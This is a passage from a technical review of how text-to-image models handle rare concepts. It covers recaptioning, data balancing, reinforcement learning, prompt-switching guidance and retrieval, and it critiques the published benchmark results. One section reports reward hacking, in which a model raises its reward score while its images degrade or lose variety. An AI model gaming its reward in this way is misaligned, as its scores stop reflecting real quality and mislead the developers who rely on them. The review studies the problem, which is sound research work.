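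The benefit depends on the captioner's accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 brim-full wine glasses among 100,000, ordinary captions gave the prompt "full" only a 2.4% chance of producing one. Suppose a captioner correctly describes 95 of the 100 full glasses as full and mislabels 0.1% of the others as full. The chance then rises to 49%, the share of captions containing "full" that belong to full glasses. If the captioner mislabels 2% of the others, the chance is only 4.5%. Captioners also share the weaknesses of other multimodal language models. One that wrote "a small brown dog" for every terrier would remove the breed names in the original captions.

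Training a model on 100-word captions may also put five-word prompts out of distribution. Expanding a short prompt before generation makes it more like the training captions, but the expansion can add default details of its own, as it did with DALL-E 3's pastures.

### Making the missing images

Better captions cannot help if the training data contain no suitable picture. Public data are especially scarce for image editing, which requires pictures of the same scene before and after a change. To train OmniGen2, Wu and colleagues made such pairs with an inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of an image. The inpainting model replaced part of a real photograph with content that was not specified in advance, and a multimodal language model then wrote the instruction for turning the altered version back into the original. OmniGen2 learned to produce the real photograph from the altered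 one, so its training targets did not contain the inpainting model's flaws.

Earlier datasets used the reverse order, starting with an instruction that the inpainting model often failed to follow. Inpainting is also poorly suited to changes in pose or expression, so Wu and colleagues took more image pairs from video frames with a steady viewpoint. OmniGen2 still often failed to change a person's body shape, probably because real examples of such changes are scarce.

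Developers can also train on another generator's output, but a generator that draws every wine glass a third full cannot supply images of full ones. A simulator can produce any case its programmer can specify, and training on simulated videos has improved how a video model depicted gravity. But simulated scenes may not look like the photographs that users want.

### More data or better balance?

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) examined whether rare concepts need more images or a larger share of the training data. The researchers chose pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, such as pianos and submarines. They started with a model trained on neither concept and fine-tuned it on separate pictures of each. They then prompted it to generate both in one image, and a model judge checked whether both were present and whether the relationship between them matched the caption.

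| Pair | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as many images at the same ratio of piano to submarine pictures made no clear difference, but discarding 99% of the piano pictures nearly tripled the success rate. Each figure comes from only 25 captions, though the effect of balance is too large for the small sample to explain. A stronger objection is that every run lasted 20,000 steps, so each submarine picture appeared about 50 times as often in training on the balanced set as on the larger unbalanced one. The model may have needed only more training on submarines, which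 a longer run on the unbalanced set would test.

The researchers also found that success rose with concept frequency. They took six concepts from each of several frequency bands, paired them within each band, and tested 75 captions per band. This test gives more direct evidence about generators than the aesthetic scores of Udandarao and colleagues, because the judge checked whether the concepts were in the picture. Increasing model size helped much less beyond 200 million parameters.

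### A loss that favours rare concepts

Discarding common images wastes data, and weighting each image by frequency is awkward when its caption mentions several concepts. *Imbalance in Balance* therefore estimates rarity from the model's own predictions. The uncaptioned prediction that guidance relies on averages over the whole dataset, so it lies closer to common concepts. For two concepts with frequencies φ₁ and φ₂ and predictions e₁ and e₂, the average is φ₁e₁ + φ₂e₂, and

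e₁ − average = φ₂ (e₁ − e₂)

e₂ − average = φ₁ (e₂ − e₁)

If the first concept makes up 99% of the data, the second is 99 times as far from the average. The researchers turn this distance into a weight D in the training loss:

L = 0.9 D ‖ε − ε̂(x, c)‖² + 0.1 ‖ε − ε̂(x)‖², where D = |ε − ε̂(x)|^0.8

Here ε is the noise added to the image, ε̂(x, c) is the model's prediction of that noise with the caption, and ε̂(x) is its prediction without the caption. For stability, D uses the true noise ε instead of ε̂(x, c). Each region of the image has its own D, so a submarine can get more weight than the piano beside it. A region with ten times the prediction error of another without the caption gets 6.3 times the weight. An exponent of 0 gives the ordinary loss, and exponents near 2 distorted the colours.

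With many concepts, the distance D is a much weaker indicator of frequency. It equals 1 − φ times the concept's distance from the average of all the others, and in a dataset with 20,000 concepts, 1 − φ is close to 1 for almost every concept. D therefore mostly reflects how much a concept differs from the rest of the data. Rare concepts did tend to have larger distances in the researchers' measurements, but these covered only eight concepts. D also rises in regions that are hard to predict for other reasons, such as fine texture, so the loss may help partly by concentrating on difficult regions, whether or not they contain rare concepts.

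To test the loss, the researchers built Inert-CompBench from concepts that combine poorly with others. Each of its 1,000 prompts pairs a common concept with one at least 100 times rarer that seldom occurs with it. GPT-4 wrote five prompts for each pair. The table compares versions of a one-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 31 million recaptioned images. LC-Mis is an earlier test of difficult concept pairs.

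| Training | Inert-CompBench | LC-Mis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44% | 46.2% |
| New loss in the last pass only | 46% | 51.8% |
| New loss throughout | 57% | 62.9% |

The 13-point gain on Inert-CompBench is too large to come from the choice of prompts, although it is based on single training runs. The 2-point gain from fine-tuning could easily be noise. Fine-tuning worked better on a small dataset limited to ten concepts, where the success rate rose from 33.3% with no weighting to 49.3% with frequency-based weights and 65.7% with the new loss. A developer who wants to improve a model on a few known concepts may therefore not need to train it from scratch.

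### Rewarding correct images

Reinforcement learning trains a model on how well its generated images match their prompts, which ordinary training never checks. The model generates images, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *Flow-GRPO*, with GenEval's object detector as the scorer. If a prompt asks for n objects and the detector finds m, the reward is

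r = 1 − |m − n| / n

The model generates a group of images for each prompt, and the advantage of each image is its reward relative to the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images generated for the prompt "four giraffes" show 4, 4, 3 and 2 giraffes. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and their advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training raises the probability of the steps that produced the first two images and lowers it for the other two.

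This requires steps that have probabilities. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow matching model, a close relative of diffusion models that learns a velocity v for moving from noise to an image. Its path normally contains no randomness after the seed. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + [v + (σ² / 2t)(x(t) + (1 − t)v)] Δt + σ√|Δt| ε

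Time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and σ sets the amount of fresh noise. Each step is now a draw from a bell-shaped distribution with a known probability. Training then maximises the average, over images and steps, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A) − β KL

where ρ is the step's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping ρ limits how much one update can change the model. The KL term, with strength β, penalises movement away from the original model. Generating training images in 10 steps instead of 40 made the process over four times as fast.

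The method can learn from a group of images only if their rewards differ. A model that satisfies a prompt 5% of the time has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is about 2%. Partial credit makes counting easier to learn, because a picture with five of seven requested flamingos scores higher than one with two.

### What carries over to unrewarded requests

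Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on new prompts of the kind rewarded in training and on prompts of other kinds. The last three rows show results on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relations differ substantially from those in the training prompts.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% |
| 20 types of object absent from the rewarded prompts | 64% | 90% |
| 5 or 6 objects, after rewards for 2 to 4 | 13% | 48% |
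| Spatial relations in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Numbers of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The gains on new objects and higher counts are good evidence that the model learned more than a list of rewarded prompts. But the objects were new only to the reward training. Stable Diffusion's original training data probably included all of them, along with many pictures of five or six things.

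The GenEval score probably overstates the improvement, because the same detector supplied the rewards and scored the test. Kamath and colleagues found that this detector rejects many correct pictures, so a score of 95% suggests that the reward also favoured pictures whose contents were easy to detect.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

A model can raise its reward in unintended ways, which is called reward hacking. Without the KL penalty, Liu and colleagues' model still reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences, removing the penalty left the quality scores intact, but different seeds produced nearly identical images. Even with the penalty, reward hacking occurred for some prompts.

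Rewarding a model for generally attractive images is particularly risky for unusual requests, because a familiar picture can be more attractive than the one requested. Wu and colleagues added such a reward, HPSv3, to OmniGen2's training on image editing. Visual quality rose from 7.95 to 8.22 out of 10, but the score for following the instruction fell from 7.30 to 6.87. They call this a collapse, though 6.87 was still above the 6.72 the model scored before any reward training. On a separate test of placing supplied subjects in new scenes, the score fell from 7.18 before reward training to 6.82.

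*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of reward hacking in this setting. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) mainly follows the method of Liu and colleagues but combines a reward for attractiveness with one for matching the prompt.

### Out of distribution for the reward only

OmniGen2 is a difficult case because Wu and colleagues use "out of distribution" for tests that supplied no reward during training. They trained the model in three stages: image editing, GenEval prompts, and in-context generation, which reproduces a supplied person or object in a new image. The table shows how each kind of reward affected the other tasks.

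| Reward training | GenEval | Editing | In-context generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 6.28 | 7.18 |
| Editing only | 0.79 | 7.01 | 7.71 |
| GenEval only | 0.94 | 6.30 | 7.24 |
| Drawing written text only | 0.78 | 6.13 | 7.33 |
| In-context generation only | 0.78 | 6.39 | 7.38 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 7.21 | 7.95 |

Training on GenEval prompts barely affected the other two tasks. Training with editing rewards improved in-context generation more than training with in-context rewards did, but the editing stage lasted 700 steps and the in-context stage only 200.

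Two further benchmarks, Emu-Edit and OneIG-Bench, served as the out-of-distribution tests. Neither is clearly outside the original training data, which included large editing datasets and about 150 million captioned images. Wu and colleagues report that their chosen order of stages beat both the original model and the alternatives on every measure. Their results support this claim for the original model but not for the alternatives.

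| Stages, in order | Similarity to source, CLIP | Similarity to source, DINO | Match with target caption | OneIG-Bench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.823 | 0.309 | 0.787 |
| GenEval, editing | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.311 | 0.816 |
| GenEval, editing, in-context | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.312 | 0.821 |
| Editing, in-context, GenEval | 0.868 | 0.826 | 0.310 | 0.824 |
| Editing, GenEval, in-context (chosen) | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.311 | 0.829 |

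Training on GenEval and then editing, with no third stage, gave higher scores on both measures of similarity to the source image. Another order gave a slightly higher score for matching the target caption. The similarity measures are also poor guides to editing, since a model that returned the source image unchanged would get a perfect score. The improvement on OneIG-Bench is more informative, but it mainly shows that the gains from rewarding the model for following prompts carried over to other prompts.

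### Examples or rewards for language models

In multimodal language models, the usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of correct answers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and equal computation for each method. The tasks were a card game, in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24, and navigation through real streets. The table covers the versions with images, and its first column of results is for the model both methods started from.

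| Change between training and test | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions such as "left" instead of "north" | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every result, while supervised fine-tuning lowered every one. Where the rules changed, much of the gap between the two methods came from the drop caused by supervised fine-tuning. The prompt stated the new rule, but every training answer had followed the old one, so fine-tuning never penalised a model for ignoring the rule in the prompt. A model that kept answering "north" when the prompt allowed only "left" or "right" would score almost nothing.

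The title claims more than these results support. On the card game with images, supervised fine-tuning also failed to match reinforcement learning under the trained rule, so the comparison is partly between a method that learned the task and one that did not. The city percentages would match 3, 2 and 14 successes on 18 routes. If those are the counts, the fall from 16.7% to 11.1% is a difference of one route. Reinforcement learning also depended on the model it started from. In a text-only version of the card game, it failed without earlier supervised fine-tuning because the original model's answers were too disorganised to score. It also could not repair a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

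A later study, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts the gap but looks for its cause in the training data, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it. It also notes that small models can reason better after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. Using supervised fine-tuning to train a model on both card rules, then testing it on a third, would show how much of the failure Chu and colleagues reported came from a lack of variety in the training data.

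### Why generators rarely use invariant features

Researchers working on classifiers developed domain generalization long before these methods. It involves training a classifier on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, often to learn features that predict the label equally well in all of them. With such features, the classifier can recognize a dog whether it is drawn or photographed.

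Training for invariance across domains has been little used in generative work, probably mainly because a generator has to preserve the differences between domains. A user who asks for a sketch wants a sketch. Many of these methods also need a domain label for each example, which web images lack. Invariance would make more sense in the text encoder, where "dog" in English and Faroese should lead to the same kind of picture.

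Results from classifiers give developers of generative models little reason to adapt specialised domain-generalization methods. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight of these methods with ordinary training on data pooled from the training domains. The datasets used different combinations of video, sound, text and machine vibrations. The last column of the table shows accuracy for a model trained on the test domain itself.

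| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions in kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Machine faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for machine faults. The more serious problem is that the gains are inconsistent across tasks. The best method for kitchen actions scored below ordinary training on machine faults, so a developer could not safely choose it for an unfamiliar domain. The study tested no generative models, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

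### Which gaps these methods close

Recaptioning helps when the training data contain a suitable image but its caption does not describe the relevant content. The new caption supplies that description, so requests that were outside the support of the training distribution are now covered by it. Adding synthetic images does the same when the image itself is missing. Later success on these requests is useful, but it is not evidence that the model can generalize beyond its training data.

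Balancing the training data gives rare cases more influence without widening the range of cases the data covers. The benefit can extend to new combinations, such as the piano and the submarine, which never appeared together in a training image. Rewarding correct images helps the model use its existing abilities more reliably, including on objects and counts that earned no reward. None of these experiments shows that rewards can extend a model beyond the range of its original training.

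If the right output for a condition changes, as with "football" in Britain and America, the model needs information about the new meaning. In the card game, the prompt contained this information, but supervised fine-tuning on one rule made the model worse at using it. Training on both meanings, with a cue for each, would directly address this problem.

A developer could probably fix the clock failures by training the model on rendered images of a clock at all 720 one-minute settings, each captioned with its time. The training data would then cover a request for 2:35. The developer would need a separate test to find out whether the model could also set the needle of a pressure gauge to an unfamiliar value.

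## Remedies at the moment of generation

Most users of an image generator cannot retrain it, and retraining cannot cover every unusual request. Other remedies leave the trained network unchanged and alter how it produces a single picture. They can combine several conditions, switch prompts partway through generation, or supply information from a language model or a search.

### Combining conditions in one run

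An ordinary generator receives "a pink sky, a sailboat and overwater bungalows" as one condition and may leave something out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, turned each part into its own condition. Their operator for conjunction (AND) repeats four steps:

1. The network predicts the noise ε in the current image without any condition.
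2. It makes a separate prediction εᵢ for each condition, such as "a pink sky".
3. The sampler adds up the differences, with a weight wᵢ for each condition: ε̂ = ε + Σᵢ wᵢ (εᵢ − ε).
4. It removes some of the predicted noise ε̂ and repeats the process on the result.

This is the same as ordinary guidance when there is only one condition. For several conditions, it follows from the product formula for independent conditions. Three conditions need four predictions per step, compared with two for a single condition, so the computation roughly doubles.

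Negation (NOT) subtracts the prediction for an unwanted concept u from the prediction for a wanted one c:

ε̂ = ε + w (ε_c − ε_u), which corresponds to p(x) [p(x | c) / p(x | u)]ʷ

The wanted concept is necessary because "not dark" alone could describe a bright picture or random noise. The same arithmetic would apply to techno without drums. Suppose half of all tracks have drums, as do 95% of those captioned "techno" and 99% of those captioned "drums". The odds of drums are then 1, 19 and 99, and the formula gives 1 × 19 / 99 = 0.19 at w = 1, a probability of 16%. At w = 2, the probability is 4%. The method requires the model to have learned what "drums" means, but not what "without" means.

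Liu and colleagues tested conjunction on computer-drawn CLEVR scenes. They trained a model on 30,000 images of one to five objects, each labelled with the position of only one object, and then requested up to three positions at once.

| Positions requested | All correct | Expected if errors were independent | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 59.2% | 74.7% | 28.2% |
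| 3 | 31.4% | 64.5% | 7.3% |

The method clearly beat its predecessors, but its accuracy fell faster than the errors on individual conditions would explain, so combining the conditions caused additional errors. Relations such as "left of" were harder still, and accuracy fell from 60.4% for one relation to 2.8% for three. The position test was also favourable in one respect, because the training images already contained up to five objects, which avoids the zero-probability problem that Bradley and colleagues identified.

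Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in GLIDE, a pretrained text-to-image model. It could not add a person to a scene because its developers avoided training it on images of people. It drew a red bear when the prompt asked for a bear in a red forest. It also failed to give one object the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower, probably because both conditions act on the same pixels. Combining models trained on different datasets had limited success.

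### Finding the parts inside a trained model

Composable Diffusion needs someone to name the parts. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, try to find them in the model itself. The user supplies one picture of an unseen combination, such as a cyan digit on a deep red background, and the method generates more pictures of that kind:

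1. It adds noise to the picture at several levels and follows the model's unconditional score from each noisy copy until the score is close to zero, which happens at a peak of the noisy distribution.
2. It turns each peak into a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean m and a variance v for every pixel.
3. It selects the three peaks that together best match the picture, pixel by pixel.
4. It multiplies the three distributions, giving more weight w at each pixel to the peaks that match the picture there.
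5. It uses the score of the product in place of a conditional prediction during guidance.

The peaks are clean pictures, even though the method looks for them among noisy ones, because the score is zero at a peak and the denoiser has nothing left to remove. At higher noise levels the peaks become less specific, showing, for example, a typical shoe instead of a particular one.

Multiplying the distributions gives each pixel the mean

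μ = Σⱼ (wⱼ mⱼ / vⱼ) / Σⱼ (wⱼ / vⱼ)

If two peaks have equal weights, brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2, and variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the result is 0.68, which is closer to the peak with the smaller variance. An optional last step is to generate 256 pictures this way and use them to train a small add-on to the network, together with a new class label.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ColorMNIST, a set of coloured digits, and on CelebA faces. The digit model trained on 120 of 160 combinations. The other 40 contained one of four held-out pairs of digit colour and background colour. The face model trained on 51 combinations of 14 attributes, with 23 held out. The F1 scores below combine how realistic the generated pictures are with how much of the real variety they cover, compared with other real pictures of the same held-out combination.

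| Method | ColorMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Closest trained combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Three closest trained combinations | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Small variations on the supplied picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Product of peaks | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Product of peaks, with the trained add-on | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The researchers claim that both versions beat small variations on the supplied picture. That is clear for digits but not for faces, where the product of peaks had a lower F1 score than the small variations. The add-on had the best F1 score on faces but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance than the small variations, 160.1 compared with 147.5.

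The task is also easier than following a text prompt, because the supplied picture already shows the right combination. The method still takes 10 to 17 minutes per picture on one graphics processor, not counting any training of the add-on.

Two further examples tested background colours that appeared in no training image. When given a pink digit on black, the method reproduced the black background. When given a pink digit on white, it reverted to dark backgrounds from training, and the final images degraded into speckle. No mixture of the trained backgrounds, which were deep red, navy, dark purple and dark brown, produces black, although Wang and colleagues describe black as lying between them. The method therefore managed a short extrapolation to black but not the longer one to white. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learning new primitives, the basic parts from which combinations are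 built, remains a problem for future work.

### A common stand-in for a rare request

Someone who wants an image of a hairy frog usually has no picture of one to supply. Rare-to-frequent guidance (R2F) uses a more common prompt instead of a picture. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o reads "a hairy frog" and suggests "a hairy animal" as a stand-in. GPT-4o also rates the visual detail involved from 1 to 5, and this rating determines when R2F stops using the stand-in.

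Suppose that point comes after step 20 of 50. For the first 20 steps the sampler alternates between "a hairy animal" and "a hairy frog", and for the last 30 it uses only "a hairy frog". The stand-in prompt, "a hairy animal", leaves out the word "frog", which the model associates with smooth skin, so fur can take shape early. The later steps then have to turn the furry shape into a frog, which is easier than adding fur to a finished frog.

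The alternation is essential. Lee and colleagues also tried a schedule that moved from the stand-in to the rare prompt without alternating. It scored 54.1 on RareBench, the usual test for these methods, compared with 61.5 for the rare prompt alone. RareBench has 320 prompts, 40 in each of eight categories, such as unusual textures, unusual actions and relations between several rare objects. GPT-4o grades how well each image matches its prompt.

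*Not All Thats Rare Is Lost* (Ruan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical justification. If the log-probabilities of an image under the rare and common prompts differ only by a small, smooth function, the two scores are nearly equal. The sampler can then use the score for the common prompt, which the model has learned from more examples.

This holds best when the noise is strong. If the two prompts are represented by bell curves with variance 1 and means of 3 and 4, then after adding noise of size σ, their scores differ by 1 / (1 + σ²), which is about 0.01 at σ = 10 and 0.99 at σ = 0.1. If the scores stayed nearly equal to the end, there would be no need to switch prompts, and the result could be any hairy animal.

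R2F assumes that the model has learned both "hairy" and "frog" and that a good stand-in exists. Apart from the call to GPT-4o, it adds almost no time. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.38 seconds per image with R2F and 7.36 without. The main risk is that the stand-in can add unwanted features. For "a bearded apple" the stand-in is "a bearded person", and *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an apple with a beard but a badly distorted shape.

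### Four attempts to improve on the schedule

A fixed schedule can switch at the wrong time. When Ruan and colleagues prompted for a dragonfly with butterfly wings, switching too early produced a dragonfly without the butterfly wings, and switching too late produced an insect with colourful wings that lacked details of the dragonfly. Their method, RAP, compares the model's scores for the current prompt and the next one, and switches when the relative difference falls below a threshold. It also replaces the alternation with a trial step that follows the stand-in, then a correction based on the rare prompt. Both changes require extra predictions from the network.

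A small difference between scores may not mean that the image is ready, because little noise remains late in generation and many pairs of prompts would then lead to similar predictions. The difference can also reach the threshold too soon. In the categories where RAP did worse than R2F, it often used the stand-in for only one or two steps.

ADAPT bases the switch on attention, which measures how strongly each word in the prompt influences parts of the image. It also combines the two prompts into a single summary vector. From the vector r for the rare prompt, it keeps only the part at right angles to the vector f for the common one:

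Δ = r − (f · r / ‖f‖²) f

If f = (1, 0) and r = (0.8, 0.6), then Δ = (0, 0.6), which is what the rare prompt adds. The generator receives a mixture of f and Δ. This change alone accounts for 4.1 of the 7.4 points by which ADAPT beats R2F's published score, so the timing of the switch is not the main source of the gain. GPT-4o still chooses the stand-ins, so ADAPT removes only some of R2F's randomness.

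RADIANCE first has the generator make reference pictures of the object and of each attribute, then uses CLIP to compare the emerging image with them at every step. If the image starts to lose an attribute early on, the method strengthens that attribute's reference and suppresses the object's. If it starts to lose the object, the method does the opposite. Monitoring, when run in parallel, increases generation time from 7.36 to 9.34 seconds.

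The monitor can miss images that show two separate objects when the prompt asked for one. If the prompt asks for a butterfly-shaped bowl, an image of a bowl next to a butterfly still resembles both references. Ni and colleagues recognise that high similarity to both can mean two separate objects, but their rule for a single object only reacts when one of the similarities falls.

For "a hairy octopus", Jiang and colleagues add an extra term to ordinary guidance:

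s [ε(x, hairy octopus) − ε(x, octopus)]

They derive this from causal inference, as the effect of "hairy" when the model's usual associations are blocked. In practice, it has the same form as the NOT operator, with "a hairy octopus" as the wanted concept and "an octopus" as the unwanted one, which may be why strong settings damage the object. At s = 9 the octopus became extremely blurry, and s = 5 worked best on average.

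To preserve the shape, the method takes an outline from a picture of an ordinary octopus and applies it during the middle 80% of generation. Prompts for unusual shapes gave the best results at s = 1, perhaps because the ordinary outline conflicts with the requested shape. The method needs the extra picture and three predictions per step instead of two.

### Scores that are hard to compare

The table gives average scores over RareBench's eight categories. Several of the averages are calculated from the category scores.

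| Method | Base model | Base model alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2F, published scores | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 |
| R2F, five seeds | Stable Diffusion 3 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| R2F, separate grading | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| R2F | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| R2F, five seeds | FLUX.1-dev | 52.9 | 50.6 |
| RAP, five seeds | Stable Diffusion 3 | 52.2 | 61.8 |
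| RAP, five seeds | FLUX.1-dev | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| ADAPT, one seed | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| Counterfactual inference, separate grading | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |

On nominally the same base model, R2F improved the score by 14.2 points in its published results, 9.1 in the five-seed test by Ruan and colleagues, and 1.5 in separate grading by Jiang and colleagues. R2F's total scores in the first two evaluations differ by 14.4 points, almost twice ADAPT's lead over the published R2F score. ADAPT used one seed and 50 steps, while the five-seed test used 25 steps, so ADAPT's 83.1 cannot be compared with RAP's 61.8.

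RAP beat R2F by only half a point on Stable Diffusion 3. On FLUX.1-dev, neither method beat the plain model on average, but on Sana both gained about eight points.

Counterfactual inference scores about nine points higher than plain Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its own study also puts it 13 points ahead of R2F, but that comparison is less fair because R2F was run on an older base model. The most direct comparison between two methods is on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where RADIANCE leads R2F by three points. With 320 prompts, each of those two averages could have a standard error of about two points, and R2F scored slightly higher on relations, 64.4 to 63.1.

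Better base models have also reduced the need for these methods. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 75.9 without any of them, about the same as the published score for version 3.0 with R2F. All the methods assume that the generator can draw the object and the attribute separately, and a newer generator may already be able to combine them.

They can also worsen results on ordinary prompts. On T2I-CompBench, which has more common combinations, R2F scored 72.4 and plain Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 74.2, although Ni and colleagues do not name R2F's base model in that comparison. A developer would need a way to decide when a prompt is unusual enough to justify using these methods.

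### Planning before drawing and checking afterwards

A language model can also plan the image. According to Jiang and colleagues, the language model in RPG splits the prompt into parts, describes each in more detail and assigns it a region of the image. The generator draws the regions in parallel, and the system then checks the result against the prompt and edits it.

Such plans have not helped with rare attributes. RPG scored 36.4 on RareBench, while SDXL, the model it was built on, scored 52.0. LMD, another planner, scored about 31, compared with 33.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate grading, Jiang and colleagues also scored RPG below SDXL.

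A layout can keep a red cube apart from a blue sphere, but it does not help with a single unusual object such as a running sunflower. Describing the sunflower's legs at length does not help either when the generator associates plants with standing still. Layout regions also conflict when objects overlap, as in a prompt for a thorny building overshadowing a bearded snowman.

Written reasoning helps when the language model has the missing information and the generator can draw the answer, as when BAGEL identified a character's favourite fruit before drawing it. But this requires generating extra text, and the language model can introduce its own defaults, as GPT-4 did when rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3.

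Checking after generation works only if the generator sometimes succeeds. In the earlier example of a generator with a 5% success rate and a judge that accepts 20% of wrong pictures, the system would need about four attempts for each accepted picture, and most accepted pictures would still be wrong. If a better judge accepted only 2% of wrong pictures, 71% of the accepted ones would be correct, but each would take about 15 attempts. If the success rate is zero, checking can't help, and the only options are to edit the failed picture or change the prompt.

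Commercial image generators may reason, search and check before returning a picture, but users see only the final picture. When a model passes Cazzaniga's clock test, for example, they cannot tell whether reasoning, search or the generator itself was responsible. Finding out would require running the same prompts with and without each step, as Sheng and colleagues did with prompt rewriting.

### Supplying pictures of the concept

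A generator that has never learned what an ocarina looks like cannot draw one by combining other concepts. Retrieval addresses this by searching for pictures of an ocarina and giving them to the generator as an additional condition. This works only if a suitable picture exists and the generator can reproduce an unfamiliar object from it. Each request also requires a search and extra computation to encode the pictures.

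A search can return the wrong object, or the same typical version of the object that the generator produces by default. A search for "wine glass", for example, will mostly return glasses that are a third full. Retrieval is also less useful for combinations nobody has photographed, although a system could look up the parts separately.

Combining several references can also cause the generator to blend their subjects. In RADIANCE, which generates its references instead of retrieving them, references for a horned elephant and a hairy frog may produce one animal that mixes the two. To prevent this, Ni and colleagues ignore the references in the first steps, while the layout forms, and then assign different references to different layers of the network. Without the initial delay, the average score for prompts with several objects fell from 76.0 to 62.7.

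Few-image personalization learns a concept from supplied pictures. Textual inversion learns a new word vector and leaves the generator unchanged, while DreamBooth adjusts the generator. Lee and colleagues instead use a few reference images to select starting noise from which an existing model can generate a rare concept.

Personalization by training works only if the generator already has most of the needed visual features, since it cannot learn them all from a few pictures. It also requires a training run for each concept. As a rough guide to the length of a run, the optional add-on in the method of Wang and colleagues takes 160 updates for a digit and 640 for a face with their settings, although it learns from generated pictures instead of a user's own.

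With so few examples, a model can easily learn the specific pictures instead of the concept. Small variations on the supplied faces had an F1 score of 64.0% when compared with those faces, but 20.2% when compared with other faces that had the same attributes. A tester who checks only whether the output resembles the examples would reward copying.

### Does looking up a concept count as generalization?

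Drawing an object from a retrieved picture can require generalization when the request differs from the picture. If a user asks for an ocarina on a snowy bench, seen from behind, a system that finds a picture of an ocarina still has to separate the object from its original background and work out how it looks from another side. If the generator never trained on ocarinas, success would show that it can apply an ability to use references to a new object. A system that returned the same ocarina from the same angle would not have generalized, because the search would have supplied the answer.

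The alternative, requiring the model to draw everything from memory, confuses generalization with knowledge. No model can infer the appearance of a building that opened after its training ended, and a person who had never seen the building would also look it up before drawing it.

The position of a clock's hands follows from a rule that applies to every time. A system that searches for a photograph of a clock at 2:35 may produce the right picture without having learned that rule, and could then fail at 2:36 if it finds no photograph of that time. It is therefore useful to compare requests that the retrieved pictures answer directly with requests that require changing them.

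A generator can fail even with access to the right picture. The method of Wang and colleagues received an image of a pink digit on a white background but lost the white background, because the model's score contained too little information about bright backgrounds. A generator that uses retrieved pictures differently might avoid this problem, but it still needs a representation that can carry the unfamiliar feature through to the output.
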